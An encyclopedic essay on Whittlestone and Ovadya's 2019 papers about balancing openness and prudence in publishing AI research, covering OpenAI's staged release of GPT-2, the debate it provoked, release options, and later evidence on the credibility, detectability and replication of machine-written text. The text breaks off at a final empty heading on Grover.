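# Whittlestone and Ovadya on openness and prudence in AI research

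## Open publication in machine learning and the GPT-2 decision of February 2019

In 2019 Jess Whittlestone, of the University of Cambridge, and Aviv Ovadya, of the Thoughtful Technology Project, wrote two short papers on how machine learning researchers should publish work that others could use to cause harm. They proposed no rule for when to withhold such work. They wrote the papers because worry about misuse was growing in a field that shared most of its work freely, and researchers disagreed, sometimes bitterly, about whether that should change.

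### What machine learning researchers share

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers can share a project's paper, code, data and weights. The paper describes the method and results, the code trains or runs the system, and the data are the examples it learned from. The weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without paying to train it again.

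In their July 2019 paper *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone describe very strong norms of sharing papers, algorithms, data and models freely. They say the motives are to spread the benefits of research across society and to speed up science by letting researchers criticise and build on one another's work. The language model BERT illustrates the second motive. Google released it in full in 2018, and within half a year it had set off what the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described in February 2019 as massive waves of further research.

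Practice fell somewhat short of the norm of open publication. In their October 2019 paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers or labs always published a system that others could run. Papers often came without the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication.

Even so, a 2018 dispute over a journal gives some idea of how strongly researchers felt. The publisher Springer Nature planned to charge readers for access to a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, coordinated a petition against it that went online on a Saturday in late April. By Tuesday morning it had 2,160 signatures, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). Price (2018), in *Why are AI Researchers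 Boycotting a New Nature Journal*, relayed a later count from *Science* of about 3,000 signatures by 15 May, most of them from academic computer scientists.

The signatories of the statement, which Oregon State University hosted, pledged not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. They objected to charging authors as well as readers. They had a precedent in the journal *Machine Learning*, whose editorial board resigned together in 2001 to found a free journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. A spokesperson for *Nature Machine Intelligence* replied that selective editing costs money, and that spreading the cost among many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. The journal launched in January 2019, but the publisher made the first issue free and planned to do the same for the rest of that year's issues, as Synced's *Online Journal Nature Machine Intelligence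 Goes Live* (2019) reported.

The protest was about who pays to read and publish papers. Signers did not have to choose between openness and safety, so the protest is good evidence of how researchers felt about open access to papers. It is weaker evidence of how they felt about releasing model weights, or of what they would accept if a release looked dangerous.

### Information hazards, dual use and coordinated disclosure

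The case for caution starts from the possibility that accurate research can help someone do damage. The usual term for this, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues these hazards but does not weigh the harms against the benefits of knowledge.

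In the July paper Ovadya and Whittlestone adapted part of that catalogue to machine learning. They distinguished three types of hazard:

- A product hazard arises when research produces software that someone can use directly for harm. Their example is a rootkit, a program that gives an intruder hidden control of a computer. Such software helps people with minimal technical skill, or with motives as weak as deceiving strangers for fun.
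- A data hazard arises from detailed information or outputs, such as an easy blueprint for a nuclear weapon, or the models, training data and code for harmful software. This helps attackers who have some technical ability but no access to high-quality researchers.
- An attention hazard arises when research points people towards a dangerous possibility, for instance that a cloned voice could serve in phishing, the practice of tricking people into giving up money or passwords. This helps attackers who had not realised that a new technology could be useful to them.

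Ovadya and Whittlestone added the product hazard themselves. Bostrom had also distinguished the "idea hazard", a general idea that is risky even without details, from the attention hazard, which comes from drawing attention to things already known. Ovadya and Whittlestone appear to use "attention hazard" for both.

Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that the remedies can conflict. Researchers can reduce the attention hazard by saying nothing to journalists about voice-cloning fraud, but some public concern may be needed before telephone companies make it harder to fake a caller's number.

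Much of the research that raises these worries is dual-use, meaning people can use the same result for good or bad purposes. A program that writes fluent text can help both honest writers and spammers. Biologists and nuclear scientists had argued about such work long before computer scientists did, as Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) noted.

The settled procedure in computer security is for a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a program to tell its developers first, give them time to fix it, and only then tell the public. This is called coordinated disclosure or responsible disclosure. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) reported that several experts were already suggesting it in August 2018 as a model for other areas of computer science. Researchers might hold back a harmful result until a countermeasure was ready to publish too.

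### What OpenAI announced

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, described a new language model called GPT-2. The model predicts the next word of a text, and by repeating that step it can continue a passage at length. The lab trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). GPT-2 was a direct enlargement of its predecessor, GPT, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than ten times as many as GPT had.

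OpenAI's samples stayed coherent for a page or more. The model produced a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects. It also repeated itself and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It scored 63% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long stretch of preceding text. The previous record was 59%, and people score above 95%.

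OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, which it reported as having 117 million parameters. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people might use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, post abusive or fake content on social media, and write spam and phishing messages, all in bulk.

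OpenAI presented the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but believed that withholding the weights would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said in a live discussion that month that they were not highly confident people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones. Axios knew of no earlier case in which a major research organisation had kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

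### The critics

Many machine learning researchers criticized the decision, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved of it, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, a look back at 2019 by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University.

Three days after the announcement, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton set out the critics' case in a blog post, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He thought the work was good and agreed that the samples were more coherent than earlier ones, but he saw it as a continuation of work already under way across the field. The large language models BERT and ELMo had come out the year before, and a Google team had recently used the same kind of model to generate surprisingly coherent piano music. Lipton thought that tens of equally strong labs might have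 produced the next advance within a month or two. He argued that withholding GPT-2 made sense only if OpenAI had something the others lacked, and he could not see from the paper that it did.

Lipton also objected to the publicity. Major newspapers published stories, one with a headline about the "robot apocalypse", at the same time as OpenAI's own post, and he thought the lab had probably orchestrated this. He accused it of habitually playing up safety to publicize immature work.

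Lipton found it plausible that OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried, and he had regarded machine-written text as a social risk since 2015, when he trained networks to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had already conceded that others could copy the model, he replied that addressing an objection is different from answering it convincingly, and that a "PR stunt" was the wrong way to start a serious discussion. In the October paper, Whittlestone and Ovadya cite him for the view that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous bid for hype, but they leave out his concessions about the staff's sincerity and the risk of machine-written text.

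EFF criticized the comparison with computer security. Coordinated disclosure works because a vendor can repair the flaw, but no vendor can fix society's vulnerability to convincing fake news. Coordinated disclosure also ends in publication, whereas in February OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. EFF complained that a few journalists had been able to try the model while academics had not, and that OpenAI had listed risks instead of assessing them rigorously.

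Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in his Gradient article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that secrecy is the wrong defence against technologies that deceive. He thought Photoshop did little lasting damage because everyone knows that people doctor photographs, and he wanted the public to see what language models could do for the same reason. He accepted that briefly delaying a release might sometimes be wise, provided the lab committed to a date.

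### The supporters

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, tried to work out what withholding the weights would achieve. The earlier GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and he multiplied that by ten for the larger model. Renting 80 processors for a month would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. He concluded that another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to catch up. He considered this delay useful because releasing a dangerous tool with no warning resembled a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a software flaw before anybody has had a chance to prepare.

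The same $100,000 was also an argument against OpenAI's decision, because a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily find the money, whereas the small groups that might build defences could not. Howard ended that post undecided. By 21 February he was telling Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing but communicated it poorly.

Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, was more concerned with the field's habits than with GPT-2 itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe (2019) argued that cheap, unlimited, human-quality text would let people without money run large disinformation campaigns and let governments expand their existing ones. He would not say whether GPT-2 had reached that level, but he argued that some piece of research eventually would and that the field should agree on standards before then, perhaps through a workshop and a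 safety checklist for authors.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made a similar argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, calling GPT-2 a good toy example for practising for harder cases. He did think it dangerous in one way, as a tool for astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Astroturfing had so far been either expensive, when people wrote the messages, or easy to spot, as with the false comments sent to the US communications regulator in its net neutrality dispute, which used nearly identical wording. GPT-2 could write endless short comments that all differed. Like Howard, he admitted that the governments and corporations with most to gain could build their own version.

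Lipton, Howard and Zelikman all expected others to catch up with GPT-2 before long, and OpenAI accepted that some researchers had the technical ability to reproduce it. They disagreed about the value of the delay, but nobody had much evidence on that. Howard's figures were a rough extrapolation from an older model, and OpenAI's list of misuses was a forecast. Better evidence came as OpenAI released the larger versions in stages up to November 2019.

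### The Partnership on AI dinner

In early March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, held a dinner with OpenAI to test whether review before publication could work. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe the exercise in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* Participants played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and decided whether to publish invented breakthroughs in video generation, automatic detection of software vulnerabilities, and conversation and reading comprehension. Each invented breakthrough consisted of a paper, code, training data and a trained network. One of the Partnership's working groups ran the same simulation at its own meeting.

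The players asked how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, and what opportunities would be lost by delaying publication. They also considered that if rival labs were close behind, a refusal to publish might hold the technology back by only a few months or years, so it was more practical to ask what defences people could build in that time. Several participants doubted that a company could keep a large project quiet for long, since leaks sometimes force an early decision.

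Participants also discussed coordinated disclosure, including how much notice defenders would need and whether a handful of central organisations could act on it. Leibowicz and colleagues admit that the analogy with security bugs is inexact, because very few bugs are as widespread as a technology like synthetic video. Many participants preferred to intervene earlier, since it is easier to change a project at the design stage, or not to start it, than to spend heavily on it and then withhold the result.

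A short survey of 20 AI researchers followed the dinner. One group held that openness remained the best norm in almost all cases. Another thought that review before publication might be appropriate and useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted groups. Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific and give no numbers for the three groups, so the survey shows that each view had a significant following but not which was the most common. The researchers did agree that if the field chose to restrict openness, it should standardise the norms and the terms of review instead of leaving each organisation to design its own. Even a researcher who opposed nearly every restriction could accept that, since it doesn't commit the field to restricting research.

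## What Whittlestone and Ovadya argued in 2019

In the July paper, Ovadya and Whittlestone explain how published research could lead to harm and list the ways researchers could release it. They wrote the October paper for a workshop on AI for social good at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. In it, they discuss why researchers disagree about restricting release and what a publication norm would have to settle.

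### From a new capability to sustained misuse

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe three stages that a published technique goes through before it does harm: somebody notices it (awareness), turns it into a working tool (deployment) and finds it worth using repeatedly (sustained use). Their running example is voice cloning, which helps people translate speech and edit audio but also helps scammers impersonate others.

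Groups that already use a similar technique become aware of a new one more easily. People who edit voice clips for political manipulation, for example, will probably pay attention to a demonstration of voice cloning. In an organised scam, whoever spots the technique may also have to persuade a superior that it is worth the cost, and praise from an authoritative third party would make that easier.

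Deployment depends partly on whether the group can find someone with the skill to reproduce the method from the available papers, models and code, or to remove protections such as a watermark. It also depends on how well the method fits what the group already does. Phone scammers, for example, can easily add a cloned voice to their established routine. In the United States in 2019, they could also fake the caller's number so that the call seemed to come from a relative.

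Synthetic faces had already gone through this stage. Researchers could generate fairly good ones for well over a year before websites let anyone do it without technical skill. People who set up fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could trace. Using a generated face removed that problem.

Whether criminals keep misusing a technique depends on what they gain from it. They may drop a method that is easy to detect or whose results they cannot measure. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reported a case of the kind of fraud anticipated in the July paper, and a voice expert's advice that families agree on a safe word. A single case shows that scammers can use voice cloning, but not how profitable it is. A safe word would make the fraud less profitable without restricting anyone's access to the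 software.

Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that misuse becomes much harder to address once a tool is easy to use and has proved profitable. They call this the "access ratchet", because people generally cannot undo an increase in access. They use the idea to answer researchers who argue that a capability is safe because nobody has misused it yet. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without anyone building an easy-to-use product from it, and its creators had kept their code private. The lack of misuse could therefore reflect how much effort misuse would have taken, and that effort could fall.

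Some harms are less direct. A group that gains political power through disinformation can use that power to spread more of it and to block countermeasures, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call a "disinformation ratchet". People can also dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. The July paper cites a coup in Gabon whose supporters justified it by alleging that a video was fake. This tactic works as long as the public knows such tools exist, so restricting a tool does little to prevent it.

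### Four obstacles to limiting access

Ovadya and Whittlestone name four problems for anyone who hopes to prevent misuse by limiting access to research:

- The composition problem is that two harmless-looking pieces of research can become dangerous when someone combines them. They suspect that machine learning is especially exposed to this, because researchers often adapt a model trained for one task to another.
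- The slow drip problem is that research can advance in such small steps that no single paper clearly crosses from safe to dangerous.
- The conflation problem is that a field's legitimate goal may itself be a weapon. A program that holds convincing conversations could support people or manipulate them in large numbers.
- The defector problem is that some labs may ignore an agreement to hold back and gain a competitive edge over those that keep it.

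Whittlestone and Ovadya reply that restrictions could still reduce harm by slowing the spread of harmful tools while people prepare defences. This answers the defector problem well, because a delay can help even if another lab will eventually publish. It is a weaker answer to the slow drip problem, because a lab that can't tell which paper is dangerous doesn't know which one to delay. They also concede that release may not be the most important place to intervene, and that the choice of what to research matters too.

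### The release menu

Much of the GPT-2 debate treated release as a yes-or-no decision. The July paper divides it into three:

- Content: a lab can release a system that others can run, a system they can modify, source code, training data, trained models, a paper or concept, or ideas for harmful uses. Each can be more or less complete.
- Timing: it can release at once, on a set date, or after an outside event such as another group's replication. It can reassess the risk at regular intervals, or release increasingly powerful versions in stages.
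- Distribution: it can release to the public, approve requests case by case, give audited people and organisations access up to a certain safety level, or share within a trusted research community.

Picking one option from each group gives 140 combinations, and a lab can also pick different options for a project's paper and its model. Two later releases of speech software show how much these choices affect who benefits.

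OpenAI combined several restrictions on Voice Engine, a model that imitates a speaker from a 15-second recording. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), it said it was testing the model with a small group of trusted partners and had not decided whether to release it widely. Partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

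The partners included an education company, a translation service and a health system. Doctors at the health system used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. No one outside the group had access, including researchers who might have wanted to study or detect cloned voices. Partners could not let individual users create voices of their own, so a person losing their speech needed an approved institution to act for them. OpenAI has since made voice creation from recordings available to eligible customers, who must apply through its sales team and supply a recording of the speaker's consent.

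Microsoft released *VibeVoice* far more openly on 25 August 2025. The model could turn text into as much as 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Anyone could use it without asking permission, including hobbyists, small companies, academics and fraudsters. On 5 September Microsoft announced that it had removed the code after finding that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. By then users had put a backup copy online, and Microsoft's page still links to the weights of one version.

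The backup is a clear example of the access ratchet. But the two cases do not show which policy did less harm, because Microsoft did not describe the misuse or say how much there was, and OpenAI could not stop scammers from using somebody else's model, however cautious it was with its own.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also list protections that developers can build into a product, such as requiring consent, adding watermarks, keeping a central record of alterations and not trying to defeat detection software. The voice-cloning company Lyrebird already required users to say particular phrases, which made it harder to train the system on a stranger's recordings. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe all of these protections as imperfect and meant to be used together.

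### The two clauses of the Montréal Declaration

The October paper starts from a conflict between two principles in the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a statement of ethics that citizens, experts and officials helped to draft. Under its prudence principle, when misuse of an AI system is highly probable and endangers public health or safety, "it is prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination to its algorithm". But under its democratic participation principle, "Artificial intelligence research should remain open and accessible to all."

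The openness clause is unconditional, but the prudence clause applies only when two conditions both hold, so it would not cover even a catastrophic misuse if that misuse were unlikely. Whittlestone and Ovadya omit the words "to its algorithm" when they quote the prudence clause, which makes it look broader than it is. The full clause covers the algorithm of a dangerous system, whereas the openness clause covers research in general.

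The Declaration also offers some help with the conflict. Its drafters wrote that, as a general rule, one principle's field of application sets the limits of another's. The democratic participation principle requires public authorities to disclose their decision-making code, but exempts algorithms that would be seriously dangerous if misused. A reader could therefore treat the prudence clause as an exception to openness, but someone would still have to judge when misuse is probable enough for the exception to apply.

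Whittlestone and colleagues at Cambridge had already developed a method for such conflicts. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) argued that principles such as fairness and social benefit win wide agreement because they commit people to very little. They proposed studying "tensions", conflicts between important values or goals where it appears necessary to give up one to achieve the other. For instance, a UK House of Lords committee had called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. That rule might keep patients from using a program that diagnoses disease more accurately than doctors but cannot explain its diagnoses.

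The remedy depends on the kind of conflict. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI*, a longer report by the same group and one other colleague, distinguishes true dilemmas, dilemmas in practice and false dilemmas. Antigone faces a true dilemma because she cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. A society facing a true dilemma has to choose, and the researchers recommend public deliberation over relying on a cost-benefit calculation alone. A dilemma in practice comes from the limits of current technology or resources, so people can look for a better method or postpone using the technology. In a false dilemma, people have overlooked an option that protects both values and either already exists or could be found with more time.

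Whittlestone and Ovadya treat the conflict between openness and prudence as mainly a practical one that better procedures could ease, but they do not rule out a deeper tension. On their workshop poster, though not in the paper, they recommended identifying where such a tension exists and needs ethical and philosophical analysis.

### Three beliefs behind the disagreement

Whittlestone and Ovadya hypothesise that the weight a person gives to openness or prudence usually follows from more specific beliefs about risks, whether restrictions work, and what the field will need later. They suggest that most disagreements come from these beliefs. Some researchers, however, value openness so highly that they would reject any restriction on principle.

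Supporters of restriction worry that malicious users might do catastrophic damage. Their opponents fear that secrecy would give a few wealthy labs and countries disproportionate control over AI. In the July paper, Ovadya and Whittlestone add that withholding a system can cause confusion or panic by making it seem more threatening than it is. People who expect serious harm soon may accept some concentration of power to avoid it, but those who expect it later may prefer to wait and reassess.

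Sceptics argue that withholding research is ineffective because, if enough people want a technology, another group will develop and release it anyway. Supporters answer that a delay gives defenders time, as it does in computer security. The two sides also disagree about whether publication helps defenders or attackers more. Defenders can build on public research, but spam filters reportedly depend on spammers not knowing exactly how they work.

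Beliefs about future needs can justify preparing now, even if current systems are harmless. The field has reason to develop its procedures early if much more dangerous systems are coming soon, but the effort is much less worthwhile if they are a long way off or if restrictions will never work.

### Five questions and three models from other fields

To replace a general argument about openness with something a field could act on, the October paper lists five questions that it must consider:

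1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Under what circumstances should researchers use each one?
3. What process should govern the decision?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage and fund all this?

The release menu addresses the first. For the others, Whittlestone and Ovadya look to fields with established procedures, which the July paper describes in more detail.

In biosafety, specialist organisations such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sort microorganisms into risk levels, each with its own precautions. Laboratory staff can handle the least dangerous at an open bench, but a level 4 organism such as Ebola requires special clothing, an airlock and special waste disposal. Safety officers enforce the rules within the laboratory, and outside auditors may arrive unannounced. In a comparable system for machine learning, an outside body would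 assign risk levels that determine how a lab could release its work.

Computer security offers the example of coordinated disclosure and of organisations that manage it. A researcher who finds a flaw can turn to a response team that contacts the affected parties. Machine learning had no equivalent team to tell a lab which banks or telephone companies to warn about a new voice-cloning method. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) cautioned that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security.

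Institutional review boards assess research on human subjects before it begins. They exempt projects with minimal risk, give slightly riskier ones a quick review and examine the rest in full, and they can suspend a study they have already approved. Whittlestone and Ovadya, like many guests at the Partnership on AI dinner, find such early review promising. They acknowledge that the boards make research substantially less efficient, and that early review is harder in AI because so much of the research develops general capabilities with no single use.

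Ovadya and Whittlestone caution that the existence of a procedure in any of these models does not show that people in the field follow it consistently or that it does more good than harm. They did not investigate either point, so the comparisons provide designs to try but no evidence that they would work in machine learning.

### How procedures might protect openness

Whittlestone and Ovadya define a prudent field as one with norms, processes and perhaps institutions for judging when the risks of research outweigh the benefits, and for deciding what to do in those cases. This is broader than restricting publication. They accept that it conflicts with openness "in the most absolute sense", because such a process could decide against publishing some research. But they think a field could prevent the worst misuse while keeping most of the benefits of openness.

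Their main argument concerns legitimacy. When a lab decides alone what to withhold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is protecting the public or its commercial lead. After OpenAI withheld GPT-2, some critics suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI", as Lawfare recounted in October 2019. An established process could require a lab to justify its secrecy, so that it could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to itself. Labs could also coordinate how they announce restrictions, which might prevent public mistrust and confusion.

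The July paper goes further and suggests that better procedures "could actually open up research". Organisations were already withholding results unilaterally, and researchers who shared models selectively had to vet each applicant, often through improvised web searches. A reliable vetting service could let them share work they would otherwise keep private. Such a service would be more restrictive than complete openness but would widen access compared with what some labs were doing in 2019.

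How well this works depends on who runs the process. A board chosen by the largest labs could approve their secrecy and make a self-interested decision look respectable. An independent board would need access to confidential work, enough expertise to judge it and the power to overrule a lab. Whittlestone and Ovadya ask who decides and who pays, but leave the design of such institutions to later research.

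### Recommendations and the missing threshold

Whittlestone and Ovadya mostly recommend research and experiment. They want AI researchers to study likely misuse with outside specialists, such as misinformation experts for synthetic media. They want equally serious study of the harms of reduced openness, including how other fields have dealt with them. They propose that journals, conferences and labs try different publication practices and share the results, and that major AI conferences hold regular workshops on the subject. The July paper adds proposals for a standard vocabulary for hazards and release options, and for funding expert reviewers so that individual researchers do not have to assess every danger themselves.

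Whittlestone and Ovadya decline to say when researchers should withhold their work, and they propose no risk threshold or method for weighing harms against benefits. A lab that thought its model had a 5% chance of enabling serious fraud, and that withholding it would set back a hundred academic groups by a year, could use the papers to list its options but not to choose among them. Google's policy, which both papers quote as a prominent example, likewise lists factors such as the scale of the benefit and the uniqueness of the work without specifying how much weight each should get.

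Whittlestone and Ovadya do not test their hypothesis that most disagreement comes from beliefs. One could test it by asking researchers how likely misuse is, how soon others will replicate a system and how quickly the technology will advance, then checking whether those with similar estimates favour similar policies. The GPT-2 dispute fits the hypothesis only in part. Howard and Lipton's disagreement over the value of a short delay was about efficacy, but no estimate of risk would have settled Lipton's objection to the publicity.

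Researchers could also disagree about values even if they agreed on the facts. Two researchers might accept the same estimates of how many people scammers would defraud with a voice-cloning tool and how many patients the tool would help to speak, but still disagree about whether to release it.

Ovadya was more prescriptive when writing alone. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, he argued that funders and developers should not support a synthetic media tool unless its makers had at least tried to reduce misuse, and that app stores should require protections by default. He granted that the objection "This technology will get made anyway" is partly true, but replied that people's choices affect how and when it gets made. These demands concern building and distributing tools. He referred readers to the July paper on the question of when to publish source code, but that paper recommends no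 specific approach.

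## The results of GPT-2's staged release and the debate over withholding, 2019 to 2020

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019. During those months the lab gathered evidence about misuse, while researchers elsewhere built similar models and had to decide whether to publish them. Their choices tested the belief that withholding research works, one of those that Whittlestone and Ovadya had found behind the dispute.

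### Four releases and four research partners

OpenAI's first announcement left open whether the public would ever get the full model. In May the lab explained that it would release larger versions one at a time and use what it learned from each to decide about the next. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave the full timeline in November:

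| 2019 | Version released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million) | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

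This policy combined several of the release options listed in the July paper. OpenAI released increasingly powerful versions in stages and promised to revisit the policy after six months. It gave the smaller versions to everyone and the larger ones only to organisations it had approved. According to Shevlane's doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a senior member of OpenAI admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release.

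OpenAI approved four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model's fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of texts.

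The standard agreement barred partners from sharing the model or using it commercially. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Each agreement took extensive negotiation, so Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting an organisation once, then giving it access to several models. This resembles the vetting service Ovadya and Whittlestone had proposed in July.

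### How convincing the text was

In the Cornell research, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article from its opening paragraphs. They chose the few most readable continuations and asked people whether they were credible. Readers found samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the rate was around 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real New York Times articles.

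This experiment measured what a person could achieve by discarding the model's bad attempts. A spammer who wanted thousands of articles would have no time to choose among them, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Kreps and McCain used a program to remove advertisements and other unwanted text. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

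The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, although the full model's best stories did somewhat better. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story. Many noticed errors and explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

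OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the full model added little danger once the 774-million version was public. But the 774-million version accounted for most of the measured increase in credibility, and the second study dates from October, two months after OpenAI had released that version. The evidence was therefore stronger for the last release than for the one before it. Both studies also measured only whether a story seemed credible, not whether it would change anyone's opinion.

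### How well software could detect it

OpenAI trained a detector that distinguished the full model's output from human writing with about 95% accuracy. Half the test passages were machine-written, so guessing would have scored 50%. Most passages were a few hundred words long, and accuracy fell below 90% for texts shorter than about 70 words.

Detection accuracy depended heavily on how GPT-2's words were picked. At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the user sets a rule for picking one. The rule may draw from all the words, from only the 40 most likely (top-k sampling), or from the most likely words whose probabilities add up to a set total (nucleus sampling). A detector trained only on top-k text was about 99% accurate on other top-k text but no better than chance on text drawn from all the words. When OpenAI trained the detector on nucleus samples from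 the full model, it was at least 94% accurate under all three rules.

Even a detector with 95% accuracy would be hard to use on a real website. If one post in 100 is machine-written and the detector errs on 5% of posts of either kind, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but also 495 written by people. About five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

The Middlebury researchers found a more practical use for an imperfect detector. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and tested another group's detector on the output. It missed most of the machine-written text but almost never flagged human writing. Because false alarms were so rare, investigators would have good reason to suspect a language model even if the detector flagged only 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts. The sample was small, though, and a group that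 knew which detector investigators used could tune its text to avoid it. OpenAI accepted this risk when it published the code for its own detector.

### The search for misuse

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse and no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code. These discussions had declined by mid-May. The participants seemed to know little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted their interest. If so, the announcement created a small attention hazard of the kind described in the July paper.

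This monitoring was a reasonable way to look for amateurs, who tend to organise in public, but it could reveal much less about criminal groups or intelligence agencies. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not devote significant resources to tracking state-sponsored attackers, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. It also published its findings on the day it released the full model, so they could not cover anything people did with that model afterwards.

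OpenAI could not tell how much misuse the delay had prevented, because it had no comparable model released all at once to measure against. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI found that the model needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages. If that is what deterred spammers, releasing the full model in February would have done little harm.

### The replications

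Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced the full model and intended to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him for free. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the secrecy made the project more attractive to him.

Leahy invited people to change his mind. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called him to explain how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little damage, but that labs would one day need to be able to delay a release without ridicule. Leahy agreed at once and kept the model private, because he did not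 want to be remembered as the first person to break such a norm. His model also turned out to be much weaker than he had believed.

Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their replication of GPT-2 in August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version. By most measures, its performance fell between that version and the full GPT-2. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same. Their ten attempts used $500,000 of free Google computing, but the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that a patient person could do it for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen subject and style.

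Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, estimating that four to seven months passed before an attacker could download something similar to the full model. That was longer than the couple of months Jeremy Howard had given as a minimum in February. The delay might have been longer without Google, which was competing with the chipmaker Nvidia and, by Gokaslan's account, wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its hardware.

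OpenAI had trouble tracking efforts to replicate GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", because researchers usually keep results private until they publish. Any lab that withholds a model needs this information, since the value of waiting depends on how close others are to replicating it. OpenAI was partly responsible for the gap, because Gokaslan and Cohen had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply.

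### Grover and the defensive case for release

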